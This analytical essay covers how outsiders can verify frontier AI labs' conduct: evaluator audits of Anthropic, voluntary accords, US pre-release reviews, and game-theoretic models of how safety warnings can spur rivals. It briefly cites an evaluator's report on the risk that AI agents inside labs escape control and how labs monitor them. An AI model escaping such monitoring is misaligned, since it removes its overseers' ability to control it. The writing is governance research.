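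Computing power is the easiest thing to trace, because large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. But labs now spend so much on it that even a small gap in the accounts matters. An auditor who traced 95% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026 would still leave about $500 million untraced, more than the company spent on computing in all of 2023. A secret training run could also pass for ordinary experiments, which use most of a lab's research computing.

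In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) described six largely independent layers of checks that could make such gaps harder to exploit when states agree on rules for large-scale AI. One layer uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. If each layer had an even chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it one time in 64. If a single flaw disabled the three hardware layers, the other three would all miss it one time in eight. Baker and colleagues cautioned that many of the devices did not exist yet or had not faced a serious attack.

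*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), is somewhat more hopeful. Even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, they concluded that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology, though verifying some would require heavy investment in monitoring equipment. Both studies concern governments, which can demand inspections in exchange for accepting them. A few engineers thinking of leaving a lab have nothing comparable to offer, so a government or an evaluator would have to inspect on their behalf.

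Engineers have friends who still work at the lab, so whistleblowing is their best source of information. Its value depends on how many people a secret project needs. If 100 people work on one and each has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that somebody does is 63%. If AI agents do most of the work and only ten people know about it, the chance falls to about 10%. Automating research therefore weakens one of the few checks that outsiders can use without the lab's consent.

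### Transparency and security

An honest lab may still refuse inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argued that states seldom agree to limit their weapons because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the state being monitored. They found this trade-off in the arms races between the world wars and during the Cold War, and in Iraq after the Gulf War. An inspector who could confirm that Iraq had no banned weapons might also have learned what an attacker would want to bomb. If one side needs more monitoring than the other can safely allow, they reach no agreement, even if both want one.

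An AI lab's research methods and model weights are dangerous to reveal. In the earlier example, the trustworthy lab valued being left without a rival at 10. If convincing its doubters meant revealing its methods, at a loss of 12, it would refuse, and outsiders could not tell it apart from a lab with something to hide. If an evaluator saw everything but published only a verdict, and this cut the loss to 3, the lab would accept.

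The potential entrant then has to trust the evaluator. Suppose an honest evaluator would approve 90% of careful labs and 20% of reckless ones, while an evaluator under the lab's influence would approve every lab. If an entrant starts out 50% confident that the lab is careful and fully trusts the evaluator, an approval raises that confidence to 82%. If the entrant thinks there is a 50% chance that the evaluator is under the lab's influence, an approval raises it only to 61%, barely above the 60% at which the entrant in the first example stayed out.

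An evaluator can earn trust by sometimes reaching unfavorable conclusions about the labs that give it access. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, to the sample size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic cited as evidence.

Every evaluator with access to secrets is another place someone could steal them from. In August 2026, the evaluator METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used for public AI models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

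### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The trade-off is clearest in METR's study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company, from mid-August to late October 2026, with roughly two and a half full-time-equivalent staff. It interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

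METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was that scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

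Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Under the terms of the study, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could have helped its competitors speed up. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had used this power and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. Seeing the redacted evidence might not have told them much more, since METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

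Anthropic wanted to keep this evidence from the kind of reader who might found a rival. The redactions are weak evidence about Anthropic's character, because a careful lab and a reckless one would both protect their methods. How much is redacted also seems to depend on the subject. Earlier in 2026, METR studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would escape control. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, apart from exceptions it marked, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. A lab can probably describe how it monitors its agents without revealing how to build them, but much of the evidence about why its research is going faster is a description of the research itself.

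Even so, the study gave outsiders information they would not otherwise have had. In its public report in August, Anthropic had said that the speed-up from AI was significant but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under double, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it added that the true figure could plausibly be more than double. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended stock market filing that it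 had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. It is unclear whether METR's review influenced that decision.

METR's finding probably did not calm anyone. People who already feared Anthropic learned from a credible source that it was getting stronger faster. In the earlier rule for founding a lab, this raises the chance that the incumbent wins the race. Verification makes people's beliefs more accurate, which reassures them only if the facts are reassuring. Because METR was measuring speed, its result is also not evidence about whether Anthropic has hidden projects or what its leaders would do with AGI.

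The method also depends on the lab's good faith. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both full and redacted drafts and provided more evidence on request. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not have been robust to a developer trying to game the review. They therefore work best on labs that cooperate, which are the ones a potential entrant has least reason to fear.

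### Promises that depend on other labs

Discovering a violation achieves little if it has no consequences. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models labs that make safety promises to each other and can punish those that break them. Two teams race for a prize. Each can take safety precautions at every step or skip them to move faster, but skipping them risks a disaster that destroys whatever the team has won.

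Suppose a reckless team is 1.5 times as fast as a careful one, disaster strikes it half the time, and the prize is worth 100, which the teams split if they finish together. Ignoring the small cost of the precautions, and counting a prize for more if a team wins it sooner, the payoffs are:

| | Other team is careful | Other team is reckless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A careful team gets | 50 | 0 |
| A reckless team gets | 75 | 37.5 |

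Each team does better by being reckless whatever the other does, but both would prefer that they both be careful. Han and colleagues' formulas imply that, with this speed advantage, individual and collective interests conflict whenever the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%.

The model then lets teams promise to be careful. The promise takes effect only if both teams make it, and a team that breaks it can be slowed down by the other team or by an outside institution. A team that makes no promise may race without punishment. When the risk is in the lower part of the conflict range, the most successful strategy is to promise, be careful with a team that also promises, race against one that does not, and punish one that breaks its promise. Against a team using this strategy, a team that refuses to promise gets a payoff of 37.5 and one that promises and keeps its word gets 50, so refusing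 is no longer the better choice.

Punishment also has to do little harm to whoever carries it out. In one case that Han and colleagues examined, it cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher still finishes first. In another, it slows both by the same amount, which brings the punisher to a halt while the cheat keeps moving. They found that cheats can survive when punishment is this inefficient. An institution that punishes cheats avoids this problem because it is not in the race.

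The model assumes that a team can see when its partner cheats, but the hardest thing for labs to prove to each other is that they aren't cheating. It also assumes that a disaster hurts only the reckless team. An AI catastrophe could harm everyone, so Han and colleagues' conclusion that skipping precautions is collectively better when the risk is low applies only to the teams' own winnings.

The model also leaves out newcomers, whom an agreement among incumbents could either discourage or attract. Under the earlier rule, which set the added danger of a race at 3, an entrant went ahead if its credence in serious harm from the incumbent was above 0.30. If a new lab would cause the incumbents' agreement to collapse, that danger might be 9, and the threshold would rise to 0.60. If the newcomer could join the agreement, the danger might be only 1, and the threshold would fall to 0.20. An agreement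 that is easy to join makes founding a lab look safer, so it prevents entry only if it lowers the newcomer's credence in serious harm from the incumbents by more than it lowers the threshold.

Labs can already monitor one another to some extent. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) points to a pilot in which OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety evaluations on each other's models, and discusses agreements to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Felstead warns that labs may avoid such cooperation for fear of an antitrust case, even one that would fail. Competitors have the expertise and a strong motive to find faults, but they are also the people a lab least wants to show its methods to.

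### The petition, the Paris Call and the Accord

The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition in July 2026 wanted an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios reported that signatories at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure." The petition binds nobody, but a potential entrant can learn from it that more than 1,200 employees, who are among the people best able to found a rival lab, publicly backed a joint slowdown. It is weaker evidence about their employers. OpenAI helped write the wording and Sam Altman spoke in favour of pacing, but the company risked little by doing so while no mechanism existed to hold it to anything.

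Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company that decides for itself when testing is appropriate can still avoid it, which is what a doubter would want to prevent. The promise to share alerts could be more useful, because a signatory that concealed a serious incident would clearly have broken it. The Call places no obligations on founders who have not signed it.

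The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has more detailed terms. President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on September 29. Gan (2026) sets out the text in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team that checks that they work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

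Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls it "morally binding." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In the text that Gan quotes, the companies say they are "committed to doing this" and add that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The accord has no penalties, no limits on speed, and no requirement to publish the audits.

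To estimate what the Accord could achieve, Gan modeled three labs racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, the labs put half their computing into making models more capable, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that limited every lab's research to the level best for the labs jointly would lengthen the race to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If only one lab slowed to that level, the chance would fall only to 57%, because its rivals would slow down much less.

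The Accord's audits might instead lead labs to do more safety work. If the audits raised the share of computing that every lab spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. Part of the benefit would be lost because the labs would race harder, raising the share of computing they spend on capability research from 50% to 75%. The starting 75% chance of catastrophe comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from data. When Gan started from a 25% chance, the joint rule still cut it to about 4%, but the gap between racing and cooperating shrank from 69 percentage points to 21.

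The Accord could therefore reassure a founder who worries about carelessness only slightly, because the founder would not see the auditor's findings. It would offer almost no reassurance to a founder who fears a seizure of power, because each company's own board oversees the results. The Accord also does not bind new labs. Nvidia could have changed that by refusing to sell chips to companies that stay out, but the terms Gan describes include no such condition.

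### Licensing by the US government

The US government has more power over a lab's releases than any of these agreements provides, although it also calls its system voluntary. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department assess their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order encouraging developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before a release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

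The government soon showed what it could do to a lab that displeased it. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice, though the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that a programme is not truly voluntary if the government punishes companies that do not comply.

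Someone who fears a careless lab can take some comfort from this, because the government has shown it can remove a dangerous product within days. But the 30 days of access come just before a release, and Chan's warning was about models that labs use internally long before release. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic now makes as much progress in 30 days as it used to in 60, so a fixed review period leaves its internal models further ahead of the ones officials have tested.

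People who fear that a lab's leaders will be overruled now have more reason to worry. The government that blacklisted Anthropic for restricting military uses of its AI has also shown that it can take Anthropic's models off the market. People who fear that a lab will seize power may welcome a government that can overrule the lab, if they trust the people who run that government.

Unlike the petition, the Paris Call and the Accord, this system could bind a new American lab as soon as it had a powerful model to release. But a founder would find it hard to plan for, because the rules are not public. In August the leading companies met officials at the White House to settle a framework for the reviews. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the government kept the framework secret and that smaller labs were unhappy about it. Secret rules raise the cost of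 entry most for companies that were not at the meeting. In the earlier example, raising that cost from 5 to 7 kept out an entrant whose credence in serious harm was 0.40. The entrant would stay out without trusting the incumbent any more than before, and could still found the lab in another country.

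## When safety disclosures encourage rivals

A lab can also volunteer bad news about its models, which should reassure people who fear carelessness, since a reckless lab would probably rather say nothing. But a lab usually learns that a capability is dangerous by building a model that has it, so publishing the evidence also shows how far the lab has got. Anthropic had a similar worry when it redacted METR's evidence about the pace of Anthropic's research. Musk co-founded OpenAI four months after a meeting of DeepMind's safety council gave him an inside view of the lab.

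### A warning with two audiences

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this problem with two existing labs. Laboratory A has tested its AI and may hold verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. It also knows whether its research is advanced, meaning it has passed a technical milestone but its competitor, Laboratory B, could still catch up. A can publish a warning or keep quiet. B sees only whether A has published a warning, then keeps to its research schedule or speeds up, for instance by bringing forward a training run.

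A warning tells B that the danger is real, which makes rushing look riskier. It also suggests that A is advanced, because advanced projects turn up dangerous capabilities more often, and this makes catching up more valuable. Suppose speeding up is worth *v*_H = 10 to B if A is advanced and *v*_L = 0 if it is not. It costs *c* = 2, and a confirmed danger adds *h* = 2. After a warning, B gains by speeding up only if it thinks the chance that A is advanced is above

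*u* = (*c* + *h* − *v*_L) / (*v*_H − *v*_L) = 4/10 = 0.4.

Without any news, B would keep to its schedule. The other quantities are as follows, with invented values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *q* | Chance that a lab holding evidence of danger is advanced | 0.6 |
| *b* | What A gains from publishing a warning, before costs | 2 |
| *k* | A's cost of preparing the warning, such as removing details that attackers could use | Equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 |
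| *K*_H | What A loses if it is advanced and B speeds up | 3 |
| *K*_L | What A loses if it is not advanced and B speeds up | 1 |
| *x* | Chance that B speeds up after a warning | To be found |

If B never reacted to warnings, A would publish one whenever *k* was below 2, whether or not it was advanced. After a warning, B would then believe A had a 0.6 chance of being advanced, which is above the 0.4 threshold for speeding up, so B would want to react. If B always sped up after a warning, an advanced A would lose 3 to gain 2 by publishing, so it would keep quiet. Only a less advanced A would publish, and B would have no reason to speed up.

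The equilibrium is in between. An advanced A publishes if *k* is below 2 − 3*x*, and a less advanced one if *k* is below 2 − *x*. B is willing to speed up some of the time only if its belief after a warning is exactly 0.4, which happens when *x* is about 0.43. Ding's general formula gives the same answer. It defines

*b*† = *K*_H + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K*_H − *K*_L) / (*q* − *u*) = 3 + 0.32/0.2 = 4.6,

and *x* is *b*/*b*†, or 2/4.6. If *b* reaches 4.6, B speeds up after every warning. If *q* is no higher than *u*, B never does, because the danger outweighs the news of progress.

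Now suppose a government rewards warnings and *b* rises to 3. The chance that B speeds up after a warning rises to about 0.65, but B's belief that A is advanced stays at 0.4. The reward leads more advanced labs to publish, and B's stronger response deters just enough of them to keep that belief unchanged. A has 50% more warnings to publish, and B speeds up 2.25 times as often overall. An official who checked only the warnings' accuracy and the type of lab publishing them would not notice this increase. The belief stays exactly constant only because there is a single competitor with known costs. If competitors' costs vary, Ding finds that the belief rises a little, though by less than it would if competitors did not react.

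### Why advanced labs keep quiet

In the example with *b* = 2, about 7% of advanced labs with evidence of danger publish it, compared with 16% of less advanced ones. The two groups have equally good evidence and differ only in how much they lose when a competitor speeds up. Someone who judged labs by their candour would therefore tend to trust the less advanced ones more. An advanced lab's silence is weak evidence of recklessness, but it could conceal the dangers that outsiders most need to know about.

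If *b* is no more than *K*_L, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody publishes anything, because B would treat any warning as proof of a breakthrough. Ding argues that this equilibrium is unstable. A less advanced lab has more to gain from publishing first, so B should suspect that the first warning came from such a lab.

A confidential channel makes it easier for advanced labs to report. Suppose A can tell the people who would fix the problem without B finding out, at the same cost *k*, but gains only 1.7 because the report reaches fewer of them. That is 0.3 less than A gains from a public report, but privacy spares an advanced lab an expected loss of 3*x*. If *x* were above 0.1, every advanced lab would report privately, and B would stop chasing public warnings because they would all come from less advanced labs. So *x* falls from 0.43 to 0.1. The share of labs that report rises to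 17% among advanced labs, with about half of those reports private, and to 19% among less advanced labs, all public.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes such a channel, in which developers would promptly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research. This could make AI safer, but it would not reassure anyone outside the government, because potential entrants would never learn that a lab had reported anything. Ding suggests that labs should also have to give confidential logs of their tests to an oversight body or outside evaluator. The recipient could compare the logs with labs' public warnings to see how much the warnings left out, and tell outsiders whether a lab had been candid without revealing how advanced the lab was.

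### When warnings make accidents less likely

A warning prevents some accidents by leading people to fix software or restrict access, but it may cause others if a competitor rushes in response. In Ding's numerical example, each warning cuts the chance of an industry-wide accident by 3 percentage points, but B speeding up raises it by 4. When *b* = 2, a warning therefore lowers the chance by 3 − 4 × 0.43, or about 1.3 points. The reduction shrinks to 0.4 points when *b* = 3, and when *b* is above 3.45, warnings make an accident more likely.

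Ding proves that voluntary warnings always reduce the overall risk of an accident if a lab's only gain from them is protection from an accident that would hurt it too. Such a lab publishes only when that protection outweighs the effort of preparation and the harm from the competitor's response, including the extra accident risk. Suppose an accident would reduce A's payoff by 25. Cutting its chance by 3 percentage points is then worth 0.75, so without any other reward *b* is 0.75 and B speeds up after only 16% of warnings.

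A modest reward can still help, because a lab that considers only its own losses warns too rarely. In this example, the total risk is lowest when *b* is about 1.7, which requires a reward of roughly 1. When *b* is 3, the extra racing cancels more than half the benefit.

Ding counts publicity as one such reward, so the guarantee doesn't cover a lab that publishes a warning partly to look trustworthy, even if the warning is entirely true. The guarantee can also fail if a warning protects the lab's own customers while the competitor's rush endangers people whose losses the lab ignores. So the better safety disclosures work as reassurance, the less a lab's decision to publish one proves that publishing made people safer.

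### From an existing rival to a new lab

Ding's model covers how fast an existing competitor moves, not whether someone founds a new lab. Laboratory B already has researchers and computers, and it speeds up for commercial gain. To apply to a potential entrant, the model would also need to include the cost of founding a lab, the entrant's fear of what the incumbent will do if it wins, and the possibility that a warning makes the incumbent look more responsible. Ding's model omits the last because B does not care about A's character.

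Under the earlier rule, an entrant founds a lab if the danger, meaning the chance that the incumbent wins the race to AGI and then behaves badly, exceeds 0.30. The entrant in that example put the chance of winning at 0.5 and the chance of then behaving badly at 0.5, so the danger was 0.25 and the entrant stayed out. Suppose a warning raises the first estimate to 0.6 and lowers the second to 0.4. The danger falls to 0.24, and the entrant still stays out. But if the warning reveals a breakthrough that raises the first estimate to 0.9, with the second still at 0.4, the danger rises to 0.36 and the entrant founds a lab. To prevent that, the warning would have to lower the chance of bad behaviour to one in three.

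News of a hazard also affects a frightened founder differently from a commercial competitor. In Ding's model, the news can only discourage the competitor, B. For the founder, it raises the added danger of a race, but also the loss that a bad incumbent could cause. If the danger of a race rises from 3 to 4 and the loss from 100 to 120, the threshold falls only from 0.30 to 0.29, so the news hardly discourages the founder.

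*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which a limited AI disaster speeds up the race if each developer thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Many people hope such a disaster would frighten developers into cooperating. Anyone who founds a lab out of distrust probably believes their own AI will be safer. The paper concludes that a disaster would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for harm.

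### When news of progress deters

Ding assumes that B can still catch up. If A's lead were insurmountable, news of it would make B's investment less valuable, so A would want B to know. Ding relates this case to two other 2026 papers. Kocourek and Kováč study when revealing progress in a patent race discourages a rival from continuing. Shao, Wu and Zhang study milestones that show both that a project is feasible and that the leader is further ahead. They find that firms disclose a milestone when the news discourages rivals more than it encourages them.

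An earlier paper, *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021), shows how the same news can have either effect. It models two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win. When each firm can see the other's progress, a firm with no breakthroughs works less hard after its rival makes one, but a firm that already has one works harder when its rival catches up. For a prize worth 1, a yearly discount rate of 0.1 and an effort cost of half the square of the effort, Kocourek's equations imply that the firm that falls behind cuts its effort from 0.35 to 0.25 expected breakthroughs a year, while the firm that loses its lead raises its effort from 0.47 to 0.70.

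Firms in that model can also keep a breakthrough secret or prove it without giving away the technology. Kocourek finds that they reveal it at once only if research is hard, because the rival is then probably still far behind. If research is easy, they never reveal it. A firm also never reveals its own breakthrough after learning of its rival's, so the firm that disclosed first knows less than the other. Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, applied similar reasoning to drug trials, where a competitor's early success might deter or encourage a firm, depending on how strong the competitor is.

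A success can also attract rivals by showing that something is possible. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes a model in which neither of two firms knows how hard the first stage of a project is, and one firm's early success always helps the other by showing that the stage is not too hard. This effect should be strong in AI, where a founder's investors may doubt that a capability is achievable until somebody achieves it.

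A profit-seeking newcomer with no model of its own is in a similar position to the firm that is a breakthrough behind, so evidence of a big lead will often deter it. The same evidence may encourage a founder who is acting out of fear, as may any other show of strength. A safety warning might therefore scare away investors while strengthening the resolve of the frightened researchers they would have funded.

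A lab that says nothing also takes a risk, because competitors may think it is further ahead than it is. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), points out that someone who overestimates a rival's technology may put too much into performance and too little into safety.

Disclosure by every lab could have a different effect from disclosure by one. In Gan's model of ideal open source, every lab publishes its findings about capabilities immediately. None can get ahead, so each bears all the danger that its research adds, and the labs slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. No real industry shares its findings that completely. Published findings would also reduce the cost of founding a lab, and a newcomer would gain by keeping its own findings secret.

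### Warnings that rivals do not believe

Ding assumes that a warning is proof of danger, but competitors may suspect that a lab is exaggerating to make them slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* examines this possibility with two labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. They decide whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show each other their evidence. In the model, the labs fall into a trap in which each is so afraid of losing its place in the race that it sets too high a threshold of risk for acting. Even compelling warnings then fail to make the labs act together. Labs that select evidence to make a danger look worse also undermine trust in whatever they share.

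Suppose a competitor thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is severe. It expects the lab to report a severe danger truthfully, but to exaggerate a milder one as severe half the time. A warning then raises the competitor's estimate only to 33%. If the competitor could detect four in five exaggerations, a warning that passed its check would raise the estimate to 71%. Similarly, in the model, a warning is most credible to rivals that are almost able to verify the evidence themselves.

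Rivals that can repeat a lab's test for a dangerous capability are close to having that capability themselves, and in Ding's model they are the ones a warning is most likely to spur on. A potential entrant usually has no frontier model on which to repeat the test, so it can rely on an outside evaluator it trusts, or it can dismiss the danger as exaggerated while still believing that the lab has made progress.

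### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is the closest real example of the kind of warning Ding describes. On April 7, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave twelve launch partners (including itself) and more than 40 other organizations access to the model, with up to $100 million in usage credits, so that they could repair their software. The partners included Google, a competitor of Anthropic.

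Anthropic described some flaws that programmers had already fixed, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For many others it published only a cryptographic hash, a code that would let it prove later what it had known without helping attackers in the meantime. Outsiders could therefore check part of the warning at once and more later, which should have made exaggeration harder.

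The announcement also revealed how much progress Anthropic had made, reporting the highest scores yet on several tests of coding and reasoning. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page description of the model, its first for a model it was not selling. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the dangerous abilities came from general improvements, not special training in hacking. This may have been the most useful news for competitors, since it suggested they would get the same abilities by continuing what they were already doing.

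OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing" in an interview that Ding cites (Core Memory, *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, 2026). The remark fits the early-warning model, in which a competitor suspects exaggeration. But it shows little about how large OpenAI privately thought the danger or Anthropic's lead was, because Altman had reason to belittle a rival's product whatever he believed.

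OpenAI then appeared to respond. A week after Anthropic's announcement, it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model adapted for defensive security work. In May it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to selected defenders. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that tests had found the underlying GPT-5.5 nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. Semafor's *OpenAI launches cybersecuity model to rival Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) wrote that OpenAI had acted "in response to Anthropic's" project. By late June an updated version rivalled Mythos, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026).

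The timing does not establish that the warning changed OpenAI's plans. Willison (2026) notes in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* that in February, two months before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI had launched its programme for giving verified defenders wider access. OpenAI described GPT-5.4-Cyber as preparation for more capable models it already expected to release over the next few months. Adapting an existing model can be quick, but a company could hardly have planned and trained a new frontier model in the week between the Anthropic and GPT-5.4-Cyber announcements. Ding also uses "speeding up" to mean faster work on capabilities that makes an accident more likely, and giving more defenders access does not fit that meaning.

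A researcher looking for an effect would have to compare OpenAI's actual training and release dates with its schedule before April 7, and that schedule is not public. Even if OpenAI sped up, it might have reacted to the test scores rather than to the warning, and Ding's model concerns what a competitor infers from the warning alone. The episode also provides no direct evidence about new labs, because OpenAI was already at the frontier.

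In another case, OpenAI did describe how it reacted to news of progress. In September its AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort began after OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. OpenAI also cited a leap in its own model's performance, in an account that Willison quotes too. Pointing an existing model at a list of mathematical problems takes far less money and time than founding a lab, and the rumours included no warning of danger that might have discouraged anyone.

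## DeepMind's safety board and the founding of OpenAI

The founding of OpenAI in 2015 is the best-documented case in which alarm about a leading AI lab led to a new one. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of the founders' private messages public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects a large number of them. The 2015 emails are better evidence of the founders' motives than their 2026 testimony, because nobody who wrote them was preparing for a trial. But the emails are incomplete, since the founders settled a lot by phone and lawyers chose which messages to use.

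### The sale to Google

Musk first invested in DeepMind to monitor it. Readly's *The control key* (2023) describes Hassabis warning him, in the canteen of Musk's rocket factory, that machines might surpass people and decide to dispose of them. Musk thought in silence for almost a minute, concluded that Hassabis might be right, and promptly invested $5 million. A few weeks later he described DeepMind to Larry Page.

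By 2014 DeepMind needed a richer owner. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, Facebook outbid Google, but Hassabis rejected the offer because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality. Musk also tried to buy DeepMind, supposedly to safeguard it for humanity. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power, while it looked doubtful that Musk could raise the money. Mallaby writes that Musk was still bitter a year later.

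TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview, describes safety as a formal condition of the sale. The reported terms include the ban on uses such as autonomous weapons and the safety council on which Musk sat. These terms concerned what Google would do with DeepMind's technology, but did not give Musk any ownership of it, which he had just tried and failed to get.

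### What Altman and Musk had planned by August 2015

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. Altman thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation."

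Altman's email does not mention DeepMind's safety precautions or its council. He objected to Google developing advanced AI first, and he assumed that someone would develop it. A person who believes that sees little extra danger in adding another competitor. Leaving that danger out of the earlier entry rule halved the threshold for founding a lab.

A month later Altman sent a fuller plan. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and five people would decide what that meant in difficult cases. He proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk answered, "Agree on all."

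Musk and Reid Hoffman attended the August meeting of DeepMind's safety council at SpaceX. Mallaby, quoted in *Book review*, writes that DeepMind had invited both men in good faith, and that Hassabis was angry because they had listened to its plans and then "used what they had heard to double-cross him." The emails show how much of the plan for the rival lab Musk and Altman had already agreed on.

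| | Before the August meeting | After it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mission | Build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment" | Much the same |
| Control | A board of five, including Altman and Musk | Altman, Musk and the Google researcher Ilya Sutskever, plus two outsiders they would elect (November draft) |
| Money | A spare building and competitive salaries, but no budget | Altman suggests $100 million in October; Musk wants to announce $1 billion in November |
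| Researchers | Seven to ten, none of them named | Sutskever gives his word on the day of the launch |

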